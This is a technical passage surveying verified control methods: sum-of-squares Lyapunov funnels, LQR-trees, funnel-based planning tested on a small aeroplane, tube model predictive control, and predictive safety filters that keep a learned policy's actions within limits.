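Inside the region, λ(V − ρ) is zero or negative, so −V̇ must be at least zero to make up for it. Outside it, λ(V − ρ) can be as large as necessary, so V̇ can have any sign.

Tedrake's course notes apply this method to the system ẋ = −x + x³, which settles at 0 from any start between −1 and 1. If V = x², then −V̇ = 2x² − 2x⁴. Choosing λ = 2x² makes −V̇ − λ(ρ − V) equal to 2(1 − ρ)x², which is a sum of squares for every ρ up to 1. No multiplier works for ρ above 1, because V increases just beyond |x| = 1. The method therefore finds the exact region of attraction.

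Searching for ρ and λ together would make the problem nonconvex in this formulation, because the condition contains their product. Instead, the algorithm can fix ρ, search for λ, and repeat with a larger ρ if the search succeeds or a smaller one if it fails. A region may be safe even if the search fails, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares and some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

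### The funnel condition

Along a trajectory, both V and its level change with time. The funnel at time t is the set of states with V(x, t) ≤ ρ(t), and the requirement on its boundary is

V̇(x, t) ≤ ρ̇(t) wherever V(x, t) = ρ(t).

A path that reaches the boundary cannot cross it, because V grows no faster than the level ρ. The designer also limits ρ at the end of the trajectory so that the outlet fits into the next funnel.

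Tedrake and colleagues take V from the time-varying LQR. Let z(t) and v(t) be the nominal trajectory and input, and A(t) and B(t) the linearised dynamics along it. With weights Q on the deviation and R on the input correction, the remaining cost from a deviation e = x − z is V = eᵀS(t)e. The matrix S solves the Riccati equation

−Ṡ = Q − SBR⁻¹BᵀS + SA + AᵀS

backwards from the end of the trajectory, and the ancillary feedback is u = v − R⁻¹BᵀSe. V is a valid Lyapunov function for the linear model, so it's a good candidate for the nonlinear system near the trajectory. The funnel then has an elliptical cross-section whose shape comes from S, and only its size ρ(t) remains to be found.

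The trajectory is divided into short time intervals from t_k to t_{k+1}. On each, the solver looks for three polynomials h₁, h₂ and h₃ such that

V̇ − ρ̇ + h₁(ρ − V) + h₂(t − t_k) + h₃(t_{k+1} − t) ≤ 0 for all x and t,

with h₂ and h₃ never negative. On the boundary the h₁ term vanishes, whatever the sign of h₁. During the interval the last two terms are at least zero, so V̇ − ρ̇ has to be zero or negative, as required.

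To see a complete proof of this kind, suppose that the deviation from some plan follows ė = −e + e³, and let V = e². Then V̇ = 2V² − 2V. We want to show that the level ρ can fall in a straight line from 0.8 to 0.5 in one second, so ρ = 0.8 − 0.3t. The multipliers

h₁ = 2V + 2ρ − 2, h₂ = 0.18(1 − t)² + 0.18 and h₃ = 0.18t²

reduce the whole left-hand side to −0.02, for every e and t. This proves that every deviation of up to 0.89 at the start is at most 0.71 one second later.

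A steeper line from 0.8 to 0.4 fails the test. Paths that start at the edge end below 0.4, at about 0.35, but V at first falls at a rate of only 0.32 while the line falls at 0.4. Shorter intervals with different slopes would fix this.

Tedrake and colleagues compute ρ backwards from the outlet, one interval at a time. In each interval, they first look for the largest constant level that passes the test. Under their assumptions about the dynamics, a small enough level always passes. A constant level cannot exceed the level of the next interval, so with constants alone ρ could never increase towards the inlet. They therefore also try sloping lines and keep the larger of the two levels at each moment, which is allowed because the maximum of two valid functions ρ is also valid.

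### The LQR-trees algorithm

A single funnel covers only the states near one trajectory. LQR-trees covers a whole region by growing a tree of trajectories backwards from the goal:

1. Linearise the dynamics at the goal, compute the LQR feedback there, and use SOS programming to find the largest region V ≤ ρ from which the system settles at the goal.
2. Choose a state at random. If the covered set already contains it, discard it and choose another.
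3. Optimise a trajectory from this state to the tree, trading off time against effort. The trajectory may join any existing branch at any point. If the optimiser finds no such trajectory, discard the state.
4. Compute the time-varying LQR feedback along the new trajectory.
5. Compute the largest funnel around it that passes the SOS test and ends inside the region that the tree already covers.
6. Add the trajectory, feedback and funnel to the tree as a new branch, and return to step 2.

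Discarding covered states in step 2 keeps the tree small. Checking whether a state is covered takes little computation because each cross-section is an ellipsoid, whereas adding a branch requires an optimised trajectory and many SOS programmes. The tree can still cover the region around a state discarded in step 3, because the algorithm will eventually sample a nearby state when the tree has grown and is easier to reach.

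To use the tree, the robot looks for the branch and time at which its state lies deepest inside a funnel, measured by ρ(t) − V(x, t). It follows that branch's feedback to the end and then continues on the branch it joins. Tedrake and colleagues advise against repeating the search at every moment, since the robot could switch rapidly between branches. They repeat the search only if a disturbance knocks the state out of its funnel.

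Torque limits require additional proofs because the dynamics differ from those in the basic test when the LQR feedback commands more torque than a motor can supply. Each motor's torque can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit, or in between, and each combination of these cases across the motors needs its own SOS condition. With m motors there are 3ᵐ combinations, or 729 for a robot with six motors.

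This design computes the LQR controller first, then uses the SOS test to find a funnel it can verify for that controller. In *Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming*, Majumdar, Ahmadi and Tedrake later chose the feedback controller itself to make the funnel as large as possible.

### The pendulum test

Tedrake and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation on a pendulum with limited torque, which has to swing up and balance upright. The pendulum's state is only two numbers, angle and speed, so they could plot the whole covered set as it grew. After 13 branches, 1,000 random states in a row lay in the covered set, and the algorithm stopped. It needed 13.25 branches on average over repeated runs.

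The 1,000 samples are strong evidence of nearly complete coverage, but they don't rule out small gaps. If 0.3% of the region were uncovered, 1,000 random states would all miss it about one time in 20.

For comparison, Tedrake and colleagues cite a well-tuned *rapidly-exploring random tree* (RRT) with 5,600 nodes for the same kind of pendulum. An RRT also grows by random sampling, but each node is a single state with no feedback or verified region around it. The two numbers therefore count different things, since an LQR-tree branch is a whole trajectory with its funnel. Each addition to the LQR-tree also takes far more computation than adding an RRT node, mainly because of the search for ρ.

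An earlier version of the algorithm, in *LQR-Trees* (Tedrake, 2009), allows a closer comparison with an RRT because it also extended the tree one node at a time. It covered the pendulum's states with 104 nodes in one run and 146 on average. The whole computation took about two minutes on a laptop. Verified regions therefore seem to reduce the number of nodes considerably, although neither paper compares the running time with an RRT's.

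A pendulum also has few state variables. In his talk presenting the first version, *LQR-Trees* (Tedrake, 2009), Tedrake reported results for systems with up to five and set a goal of about ten.

### The coverage theorem

The first paper left open whether the tree always ends up covering every state from which the goal is reachable. Tedrake and colleagues proved that it does, under three assumptions:

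- **Sampling:** the algorithm can sample a state in any part of the state space, however small.
- **Stabilisability:** the linearised system at the goal is controllable, and LQR can stabilise every trajectory that the system can follow.
- **Planning:** from any state that can reach the goal, the trajectory optimiser has a non-zero chance of finding a path to the tree.

By the theorem, the covered set then grows to fill the whole set of states that can reach the goal, with probability one. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a region of such states, with positive volume, stayed uncovered forever. The algorithm would keep sampling states from it, and each time the optimiser would have some chance of connecting the state to the tree, so eventually one attempt would succeed. The new branch would have a funnel of positive width around it, because LQR stabilises the trajectory and the dynamics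 are smooth. That funnel would cover part of the region, which contradicts the assumption.

The planning assumption is the hardest to check. Tedrake and colleagues argue that it is reasonable because their optimiser starts from random inputs, which will sometimes be close enough to a working solution, but they do not prove that it holds for their numerical solver.

The theorem also gives no limit on the number of branches. The paper's second example is the system ẍ = x + u² − u − 3/4, in which the force from the input can never be less than −1. The sum s = x + ẋ changes at a rate of s plus this force, so once s reaches 1 it can never fall below 1, and the goal is out of reach. States with s slightly below 1 can still return. The algorithm covers them with ever smaller funnels as it approaches the line s = 1, and it would need infinitely many to cover them all.

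### What the model leaves out

The funnels guarantee that a set of starting states reaches the goal if the system behaves exactly like the model. For the pendulum, the model in the proof only approximates the equation of motion. SOS programming needs polynomials, so Tedrake and colleagues replaced the closed-loop dynamics with a third-order Taylor expansion. The German research centre DFKI later repeated the calculation around the upright position, and its *Region of Attraction (RoA) estimation* reports that an expansion of at least third order seemed necessary. This is because the second-order term of the sine is zero at the upright position, so a lower-order expansion is just the linear model, which LQR stabilises from every starting state.

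The expansion can make a funnel too large. At an angle e from upright, gravity pulls the pendulum down in proportion to sin e, which the third-order model replaces with e − e³/6. The model underestimates the pull by 1% at 1 radian and by 27% at 2 radians. A funnel that extends to 2 radians could include states from which the real pendulum falls.

Tedrake and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation need not be conservative. In practice, they found the rest of the procedure conservative enough to compensate, because it uses only ellipsoids and low-degree multipliers. Tedrake's first paper limits its strict claims to systems that are exactly polynomial. In principle, one can avoid the gap by bounding the error of the expansion, which Tedrake and colleagues mention but did not do. For many robots, one can also avoid it by treating the sine and cosine of each angle as separate variables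 s and c, with the condition s² + c² = 1, which makes the equations of motion polynomials or ratios of polynomials.

A more serious omission is disturbances that continue, such as a steady wind. Tedrake and colleagues describe the resulting plans as "certifiably robust to disturbances". This is true of a single push, provided the state lands inside a funnel of the tree, because the guarantee then applies again from there. Burridge and colleagues made the same argument for their juggling robot, and their guarantee doesn't cover continuing disturbances either. They note that a small enough persistent disturbance cannot destroy stability, but they don't calculate how small it has to be.

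The funnel in the one-second example above can withstand only a very small push. A push w adds 2ew to V̇, and at the edge of the inlet the condition holds with a margin of 0.02. Any outward push there above about 0.011 therefore takes the state out of the funnel, at least briefly.

A larger push can make the guarantee worthless, even when the proof is exact. Without a push, ẋ = −x + x³ provably settles at 0 from every start between −1 and 1, but under a constant push of 0.4, the state grows without limit from every one of those starts. A robust funnel must satisfy the boundary condition for every w in W, as later funnel algorithms require. For this system, some intervals around 0 meet this condition when |w| ≤ 0.25, as the background section showed, but none does when |w| ≤ 0.4.

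## 2011–2026: funnels tested on hardware, and what they cost to compute

The funnels in LQR-trees are valid only if nothing disturbs the system after it enters them, and each one requires a slow search for the level ρ(t). Over the following years, Tedrake's group at MIT worked on both problems and then flew a small aeroplane using the resulting funnels.

### Searching for the whole funnel at once

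Tedrake and colleagues found ρ one interval at a time, starting from the outlet, but the best level for one interval need not be the best for the whole funnel. Tobenkin, Manchester and Tedrake (2010), in *Invariant Funnels around Trajectories using Sum-of-Squares Programming*, searched all the intervals together. Since the condition is not convex in ρ and the multipliers together, the algorithm alternates between two convex steps:

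1. Keep ρ(t) fixed and find multipliers that prove the condition on every interval.
2. Keep the multipliers fixed and find the ρ(t) with the largest total over time that still satisfies the condition.

The old ρ always satisfies the conditions with the multipliers just found, so a round cannot reduce the total, though the search may stop short of the best funnel. The algorithm needs a valid funnel to start from, so Tobenkin and colleagues begin with a level that falls exponentially from the outlet back towards the inlet, and prove that a steep enough fall always works. The nominal trajectory can come from ordinary numerical integration, because the condition concerns only the boundary of the funnel and small errors at its centre do not affect the proof.

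Much of the remaining computation comes from treating time, t, as a variable. Tobenkin and colleagues tested the method on a model of a satellite with six state variables, turning under feedback for five seconds. The condition contained powers of t up to the seventh. Their faster version removes t and checks the condition only at chosen instants, ten in each of 48 intervals. Two rounds then took about 11 minutes instead of 3.7 hours, and the funnels were nearly identical.

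However, checking the condition at separate instants does not prove that it holds in between. Tobenkin and colleagues show that if a funnel clearly violates the condition somewhere, a fine enough grid of times will reveal it. They do not say how fine, and the result applies to a funnel chosen before the grid. In practice the optimiser enlarges the funnel after the engineer has set the grid, so the funnel can grow too large between checks. Fejlek and Ratschan (2022), in *Computing Funnels Using Numerical Optimization Based Falsifiers*, saw this happen with an inverted pendulum. The funnel's volume was 63.5 when they checked every 0.1 seconds and 30.3 when they checked every 0.01 seconds. Their simulations of the same polynomial model showed that the computed funnels were wrong, which they attribute to the sparse checks.

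### Disturbances inside the funnel condition

Majumdar and Tedrake need narrow funnels so that a robot can fit between obstacles, whereas an LQR-tree benefits from large ones because a few branches then cover many starting states. They therefore fix the inlet, for example as the set of states in which a launcher releases an aeroplane, and look for the smallest funnel that contains every path that starts there.

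The disturbance enters the proof as one more variable. The boundary condition becomes

V̇(x, t, w) < ρ̇(t) wherever V(x, t) = ρ(t), for every w in W,

and an extra multiplier restricts the proof to disturbances in W.

To see how this works, add a push to the example from the previous section, so that ė = −e + e³ + w with |w| ≤ 0.1. Let V = e² and let r be the half-width of the funnel. The push adds 2ew to V̇, and we want to show that this is at most 0.2r on the boundary. The proof is the identity

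0.2r − 2ew = 10r(0.01 − w²) + (e − 10rw)²/(10r), when e² = r².

Both terms on the right are at least zero for every permitted w, and the factor 10r is the multiplier for W. The narrowest funnel then follows ṙ = −r + r³ + 0.1. A funnel that starts with a half-width of 0.8 narrows to about 0.55 after one second, compared with 0.44 without the push. Its half-width never falls below about 0.1, and if it starts above about 0.95, it grows without limit.

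The variable w can also stand for an error in the model. In one of Majumdar and Tedrake's simulations, a ground vehicle's speed can change at any time between 9 and 11 metres per second. Because the condition holds for every w at every instant, it covers both constant and varying errors.

The same optimisation can choose the ancillary feedback. The gains multiply V in the condition, so each round needs a third step that adjusts the feedback and ρ together while V and the multipliers stay fixed. If the whole funnel stayed fixed while the feedback was adjusted, the optimisation could not identify which feedback makes the funnel smaller.

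### Planning from a library

A robot that first detects its obstacles in flight cannot wait minutes for a new funnel, so Majumdar and Tedrake compute a library of funnels beforehand. The dynamics of an aeroplane do not depend on its position, so a funnel computed in one place is still valid when the planner shifts it to another. This lets a small library serve in many places. Two manoeuvres can be flown in sequence if the outlet of the first funnel fits inside the inlet of the second in the coordinates that the planner cannot shift, such as speed and roll angle.

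During the flight, the planner goes through the permitted funnels in order of preference. It tries to shift each one so that the inlet contains the current state and the whole funnel misses every reported obstacle. If none fits, the robot performs a failsafe manoeuvre, such as stopping or hovering. The planner chooses again when the manoeuvre ends, when a new obstacle appears inside the funnel, or when the state leaves the funnel. The state should leave the funnel only if a disturbance exceeds the assumed bound.

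Majumdar and Tedrake tested the funnel planner on the simulated ground vehicle, with 20 funnels, in 100 fields of random obstacles. The vehicle could see only 3 metres ahead, or about 0.3 seconds at its speed. They also tested a planner that had the same 20 trajectories but no funnels, and chose the one that stayed farthest from the obstacles. Each run lasted until the vehicle hit something. The vehicle tended to travel farther with the funnel planner, and Majumdar and Tedrake call the advantage significant.

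One of their examples, in which the vehicle can drive straight through a narrow gap or swerve around both obstacles, suggests why. The swerve keeps the planned path farther from the obstacles, but uncertainty about the speed makes its funnel wide enough to touch one. The funnel for the straight path fits through the gap, so only the straight path is provably safe. It is unclear from the experiment how much of the overall advantage came from such choices, because the comparison vehicle used plain LQR, while the funnel planner used feedback optimised to keep the funnels small.

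Majumdar and Tedrake derived a guarantee that a simulated quadrotor can keep flying forever if the obstacles in its environment are small enough and far enough apart, compared with the widths of the funnels and the spacing of the trajectories. Under these conditions, the planner always finds a safe funnel. The guarantee assumes a gentle wind that changes the quadrotor's sideways acceleration by at most 0.1 m/s², or about 1% of gravity.

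### The aeroplane tests

The real aeroplane weighed 76.6 grams, had a wingspan of 44 centimetres and flew indoors, where cameras tracked its position and orientation. Majumdar and Tedrake modelled it with 12 state variables and four inputs. They measured the propeller's thrust by hanging the aeroplane from a fish scale, and fitted other parameters to data from 15 to 20 short flights. They used about 50 launches to find which states the launcher produces, and made the funnel inlet large enough to contain them.

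Majumdar and Tedrake first computed a funnel for a single manoeuvre, a bend to the left, and flew it 30 times from different states in the inlet. The aeroplane stayed inside the 12-dimensional funnel throughout every flight. Thirty successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, at 95% confidence. They computed this funnel without any model uncertainty, because they wanted to know whether the nominal model was accurate enough. The flights are therefore good evidence for the model, but they don't test the condition that includes w. The funnel was evidently loose enough to absorb the difference between the model and the aeroplane, although the proof doesn't establish how large a difference it could absorb.

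For the next test, they extended the library to 40 manoeuvres and built 15 obstacle courses, mostly out of poles. One course included a hoop that left 23 centimetres on either side of the aeroplane. About 35% of the gaps between obstacles were narrower than the wingspan. The planner received the obstacle positions only after launch, then chose one funnel for the whole flight. The tracking cameras supplied these positions, so the test did not include the errors of an onboard vision system.

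The aeroplane cleared 14 of the 15 courses and succeeded in five more flights on one of them. Majumdar and Tedrake excluded from the count, and repeated, a few flights in which the launch went wrong, for example because the aeroplane touched the operator's hand, and the planner switched off the propeller.

On the remaining course, the aeroplane clipped a pole near the end of its flight. The planner had chosen a more aggressive manoeuvre than the one in the 30 test flights, and the feedback commanded larger inputs than the aeroplane could produce. The funnel's guarantee holds only if the inputs never reach their limits. Once they did, the real correction was weaker than the one in the proof. The funnel had passed every offline check, as it also can when the disturbance bound is too small.

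Majumdar and Tedrake knew how to include input limits, but left them out to save computing time. With four inputs, the method from LQR-trees would have to cover 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A faster method requires the feedback to stay within its limits everywhere in the funnel, which adds only one condition per input but makes the funnels more conservative.

### The polynomial model and the real equations

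Majumdar and Tedrake took another unproved step when they computed the aeroplane's funnels, replacing the equations of motion with a third-order Taylor expansion. Jaffar measured the effect of this step for a unicycle, a simple vehicle whose state is its position and heading. He computed three funnels of different sizes from the expansion, then used the true equations to check the funnel condition at 1,000 random boundary states at each of 39 instants in each funnel. None of the 39,000 samples per funnel violated the condition, but the margins were small. At the worst sample in each funnel, the margin was between 0.6% and 2.2% of the rate at which the level ρ was changing.

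The proof still covers only the polynomial approximation at the chosen instants. It ignores small numerical errors in the nominal trajectory, and it lets the feedback exceed the input limits inside the funnel. Jaffar describes such violations as rare in practice, but ignoring input limits also caused the aeroplane's collision. Random samples are more convincing for a unicycle, with its three state variables, than for an aeroplane, since 1,000 points cover very little of the boundary of a 12-dimensional set. Jaffar leaves bounding the expansion's error to future work. With such a bound, the engineer could include the error in W as a disturbance.

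The approximation can also make funnels smaller than necessary. For their pendulum, Fejlek and Ratschan estimated a volume of about 35 with the cubic model and about 64 with the original equations.

### How the cost grows

Computing each funnel took Majumdar and Tedrake 5 to 10 minutes for the ground vehicle, which has four state variables, and 20 to 25 minutes for the quadrotor, which has 12. The aeroplane's first funnel took about an hour. Its library contains 40 funnels, but only 20 had to be computed because left and right turns mirror each other. If each took as long as the first, all 20 would take about 20 hours.

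The growth comes mainly from the size of the matrix in the SOS proof. In the previous section, a polynomial of degree 4 in one variable needed a 3 × 3 matrix, because the list of basic terms (1, x, x²) has three entries. For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the list has (n + d)!/(n! d!) entries. At degree 4, that is 10 entries for the unicycle and 91 for a quadrotor. The quadrotor's matrix has 4,186 unknown entries, and the programme needs one matrix for every instant it checks. A robot with 30 joints has 60 state variables, and each of its matrices would have about 1.8 million unknown entries.

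Jaffar timed one round of the search, which consists of finding the multipliers and then improving V and ρ:

| System | State variables | Instants | Degree of multiplier | Matrix size | Time per round | Share spent in the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 40 | 2 | 10 × 10 | 8 s | 1% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 40 | 6 | 35 × 35 | 31 s | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 25 | 2 | 15 × 15 | 7 s | 2% |
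| Cart-pole | 4 | 25 | 6 | 70 × 70 | 66 s | 5% |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 25 | 2 | 91 × 91 | 277 s | 15% |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 25 | 4 | 455 × 455 | did not finish | – |

The cart-pole is a cart on a rail with a pole hinged to it. In every completed case, the computer spent most of its time constructing the programme (turning the polynomials into matrices and equations) and much less time solving it. The structure is the same in every round, so the software could build it once and update only the numbers. This would help small systems most, because solving time grows faster with system size than the rest does. Per instant, the quadrotor takes 57 times as long as the unicycle overall and 650 times as long in the solver.

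Higher-degree multipliers bring little benefit for the computing time they add. Raising the degree from 2 to 6 made the unicycle's funnel 3.8% smaller but took four times as long to compute, and made the cart-pole's 9.4% smaller but took nine times as long.

Jaffar's unicycle search met its stopping rule after four rounds. Four rounds for the quadrotor would take about 18 minutes, not much less than Majumdar and Tedrake reported in 2017 for a problem that also included wind and the choice of feedback. Both papers mention a kind of programme that allows only matrices with dominant diagonal entries and takes less computation. It scales better but is more conservative.

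### Replacing the proof with simulation

Another way to save time is to search for counterexamples instead of a proof. Fejlek and Ratschan's algorithm works backwards from the outlet. At each instant it starts with a level that is too high, and a numerical optimiser searches the cross-section for a state from which the system misses the next cross-section. If it finds one, the algorithm lowers the level to exclude that state. In their pendulum test, the algorithm accepted a level after ten searches in a row from random starting points found no such state, then searched in a similar way for violations of the funnel condition. Each search has only as many unknowns as the system has state variables and can use the original equations.

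For a quadrotor model with polynomial dynamics, this took 44 to 76 seconds, depending on the spacing of the instants. The SOS solver took 538 to 1,784 seconds, not counting the time to construct the programmes. The SOS method was faster for the pendulum, so which method is faster seems to depend on the size of the system.

The new method's quadrotor funnels were also 2% to 7% larger. This could mean that the SOS search was too conservative or that the optimiser's nonconvex search had missed some counterexamples. When Fejlek and Ratschan combined the two methods, the SOS solver needed only 158 to 313 seconds, and the funnel volumes were within about 2% of the larger ones. This suggests that most of the difference came from the SOS search. They recommend leaving any formal proof to the end rather than including it in every round.

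*Feedback-Motion-Planning with Simulation-Based LQR-Trees* (Reist, Preiswerk and Tedrake, 2016) sizes its funnels by simulation alone. Each new branch of the tree starts with funnels that cover the whole region of interest. The algorithm picks a random state, finds the nearest point on the tree whose funnel contains that state, and simulates the feedback from that point. If the simulation misses the goal or breaks a limit, the algorithm shrinks the funnels along that branch to exclude the failed path and tries another branch. If no branch works, it plans a new one. The method can handle almost any system that a computer can simulate, including one under model predictive control, and limits on the state and input need no extra proofs.

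SOS funnels lie inside the true ones if the model is exact, but the shrinking funnels approach the true ones from outside, and after any finite number of samples they may still contain states that fail. Reist and colleagues prove that these errors disappear as the number of samples goes to infinity, but give no guarantee for a finite number. They stop once 459 samples in a row have required no change to the tree. If more than 1% of samples required a change, the probability of such a run would be less than 1%.

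They tested the method on a cart-pole that had to swing its pole upright without hitting the ends of its short rail. Computing the tree took 4.8 hours and produced 245 trajectories. In simulation, the tree succeeded from 1,995 of 2,000 random starting states, and in all five failures the cart exceeded its position limit. On the real machine, it succeeded in 187 of 200 trials. Some trials began outside the intended region, but excluding them only raised the success rate from 93.5% to 94.6%.

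Reist and colleagues attribute most of the hardware failures to errors in the model, which left out friction in the pole's hinge. An SOS proof based on the same frictionless model would not have prevented these failures. A proof helps only if the engineer bounds the effect of the friction and includes it in W, so that the funnel holds for the worst case within that bound. Simulations with random friction would cover only the friction values sampled.

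## 2010–2026: tubes for nonlinear systems, and their use to filter a learned policy's actions

In a linear system, a tube can keep a single cross-section along the whole plan. In a nonlinear system, the same deviation may shrink quickly in one place and slowly in another, so control engineers let the tube change size along the plan. They later used such tubes to check a learned policy's actions one at a time, replacing any action that could take the system outside its limits.

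### Tubes that change size

*Simple Homothetic Tube Model Predictive Control* (Raković, Kouvaritakis and colleagues, 2010) replaced the fixed cross-section with scaled copies of one shape. Each set in this *homothetic* tube has the form z ⊕ αE, where E is the shape, z the centre and α the scale. At every step of the plan, the optimiser chooses α as well as z and the nominal input v, which adds only one unknown per step. It can choose any scales and centres for which each set contains every state that can follow from the previous set.

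The designer computes two numbers in advance. Without disturbances, the feedback takes all deviations in E to a smaller set, and λ is the smallest scale at which λE contains that set. Similarly, μ is the smallest scale at which μE contains W. A tube whose scale follows

α⁺ = λα + μ

then contains the true state at every step, and its scale settles at μ/(1 − λ) if λ is below 1.

For the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the correction −0.7e and the shape E = [−1, 1] give λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1. The scale then settles at 0.2, which is the smallest half-width possible with this feedback. If the cross-section were fixed at [−1, 1], the limit |x| ≤ 1 would leave 0 as the only permitted nominal state. A variable scale therefore lets the engineer start from a rough shape that is easy to describe.

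### One number for a nonlinear tube

Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2018), in *A novel constraint tightening approach for nonlinear robust model predictive control*, extended constraint tightening to nonlinear systems with a similar recursion. It needs a measure of the distance between the true and nominal states, and a feedback that brings the two together. Unlike the feedback of a funnel, this one must work around every plan within the limits. Suppose that it multiplies the distance by at most ρ < 1 at each step, and that errors in the model's prediction add at most w̄. The size of the tube then follows

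s⁺ = ρs + w̄, starting from s = 0.

After i steps the tube's size is sᵢ = w̄(1 − ρⁱ)/(1 − ρ), which never exceeds w̄/(1 − ρ). If a constraint has the form h(x, u) ≤ 0, and moving a distance s can raise h by at most cs, the plan must satisfy h(zᵢ, vᵢ) ≤ −csᵢ at step i.

As an example, consider the nonlinear system x⁺ = x + 0.2 sin x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, which behaves like the linear example near 0. With the input u = v − 0.7(x − z), the deviation follows

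e⁺ = 0.3e + 0.2(sin x − sin z) + w.

The plan z does not drop out, as it did for the linear system. But the sines of two numbers never differ by more than the numbers themselves, so |e⁺| ≤ 0.5|e| + 0.1 for every plan. This gives ρ = 0.5 and w̄ = 0.1. With the limits |x| ≤ 4 and |u| ≤ 1, the tightened limits are:

| Step | Tube size s | Limit on \|z\| | Limit on \|v\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
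| 1 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 3.85 | 0.895 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 3.825 | 0.878 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 3.813 | 0.869 |

The tube size given by the recursion approaches 0.2. Near z = π, however, the feedback multiplies small deviations by only about 0.1, and the true drift stays below about 0.11. The recursion uses the slowest contraction anywhere within the limits, so its margin there is nearly twice what is needed.

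To find ρ, the engineer needs equations for the system. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a check that linearises the model at every permitted state and input. At each point, the engineer must find a stabilising feedback gain and a quadratic Lyapunov function, then show that the Lyapunov functions change slowly enough from one step to the next. The proof relies on this feedback existing, although the controller replans at every step and never applies it.

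The bound w̄ must cover the difference between the model's prediction and the real next state for every state and input that the system might use, so the model alone is not enough to determine it.

### Tubes around learned models

When the model is learned from data, w̄ must also cover the model's error, and researchers differ in how much of the bound on that error they prove.

*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound for linear systems with unknown matrices A and B. The method adds random probing to the inputs and estimates the matrices by regularised least squares. After a computable number of samples, the estimation error stays below a stated radius with a chosen probability. The radius shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

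The controller then builds a homothetic tube that is valid for every remaining candidate pair of A and B. An error in A acts like a disturbance proportional to the state, so a tube of variable size suits the problem. Lei and colleagues intersect each new set of candidates with the previous one, so the set never grows. They use this to prove that the optimisation remains feasible.

Earlier adaptive controllers usually required the engineer to know in advance a set containing the true matrices. The new bound instead requires the disturbances to be independent, have mean zero and stay below a known maximum, which rules out a steady wind. The formula for the radius also contains the norm of the true A and B, which are unknown, so the engineer still needs an upper bound on that norm. This term shrinks as data accumulate, so a loose bound may be enough.

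*Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control using Bilinear Koopman Realizations with Proportional Error Bounds* (Higuchi and Sato, 2026) uses a *Koopman model* for nonlinear systems. The model replaces the state with a longer list of functions of the state, such as powers or sines, chosen so that simple matrix equations approximately predict the next list. A predicted list may not correspond to any real state. For example, a model that tracks x and x² might predict 2 for x and 4.1 for x². Higuchi and Sato therefore keep only the predicted x after each step and recompute the rest of the list from it.

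Their error bound is proportional to the size of the list and of the input, so it is zero at the target. Suppose the model in the one-number example had an error of at most 0.05|x| and there were no other disturbance. The tube would then follow s⁺ = 0.5s + 0.05(|z| + s) and shrink to nothing as the plan approached 0, whereas a constant bound would keep it wide even there.

Only part of this bound is proven. Under random sampling, the error due to limited data and the sampling interval is bounded with high probability. Using a finite list of functions also causes an error that more data cannot remove, and the theorem assumes that this error is proportional too. Higuchi and Sato cite recent work that can provide such bounds in some cases.

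Higuchi and Sato (2026), in *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, estimate the error set statistically instead. They propose a set W and accept it if enough prediction errors on fresh, independent samples fall inside it. If the errors on all of 10,000 samples do, their test guarantees with 99% confidence that the error on the next such sample will fall inside W with probability at least 98.4%. At 98.4%, the errors on 100 independent samples would all fall inside about one time in five. The controller also determines which states the system visits, so these states may not resemble the samples. Higuchi and Sato acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the validation data, not to the closed loop's path.

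### The predictive safety filter

In the methods above, the tube controller chooses the actions. Wabersich and Zeilinger instead let a policy trained by reinforcement learning propose them, and use a *predictive safety filter* to change an action only when necessary. At every step, the filter receives the state x and the proposed action u_L, and solves

minimise ‖u_L − v₀‖

subject to z₀ = x, zᵢ₊₁ = f(zᵢ, vᵢ), all zᵢ and vᵢ within the tightened limits, and z_N in a tightened terminal set.

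The filter then applies v₀. Here f is the model, and the terminal set is a region from which a known controller can keep the system within its limits forever. If a safe plan starts with the proposed action, the minimum is zero and the filter applies that action unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest action from which it can find a safe plan.

When the filter finds no plan of the full length N, it solves the same problem over the remaining steps of the last successful plan, one fewer each time. Once these steps run out, the state is in the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

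For the earlier linear system x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 0.2 and |w| ≤ 0.1, the backward recursion of Bertsekas and Rhodes showed that the controller can keep the state in [−0.5, 0.5], but not in any larger interval. A filter for this interval requires 1.2x + u + 0.1 ≤ 0.5 and 1.2x + u − 0.1 ≥ −0.5. If the policy always proposes u = 0.2, the filter lets this action pass at x = 0.1, where every allowed action is safe. At x = 0.4 it applies −0.08 instead. At x = 0.5 the only safe action is −0.2, so the filter applies it whatever the policy proposes.

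Wabersich and Zeilinger note that keeping a system safe is generally easier than controlling it well, so a separate filter can be simpler than a policy that does both. The same filter could correct a human driver. Because the filter works during training, the policy can explore on the real system if the initial model is good enough.

To improve the model during training, the system has to visit places where the model is still poor. The filter therefore also requires every step of the plan to use states and inputs for which the model's error set is small enough. The region that satisfies this condition can expand as new data arrive.

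### Why the filter protects against any policy

The proof starts with a plan of length N that satisfies the tightened limits. The filter applies v₀, and the system reaches a new state within w̄ of the planned state z₁. From there, the system could follow the rest of the old plan using the feedback that brings the two paths together. After i further steps, the new path would be within ρⁱw̄ of the old one.

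The old plan kept a margin of sᵢ₊₁ at that point, while the new one needs only sᵢ because it starts one step later. From the formula for s,

sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ = ρⁱw̄,

which is exactly the amount by which the path may have moved. The new path therefore satisfies every tightened limit and ends in the tightened terminal set. In the example above, the old plan has margins of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 at its first three steps. The path moves by at most 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, which leaves the required margins of 0, 0.1 and 0.15.

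This shows that a plan with N − 1 steps exists after the first step, whatever error occurred. The same argument gives a plan with N − 2 steps after the second, and so on until the state is in the terminal set. Whenever the filter finds a full-length plan, the count starts again. Throughout, the state and input satisfy the original limits.

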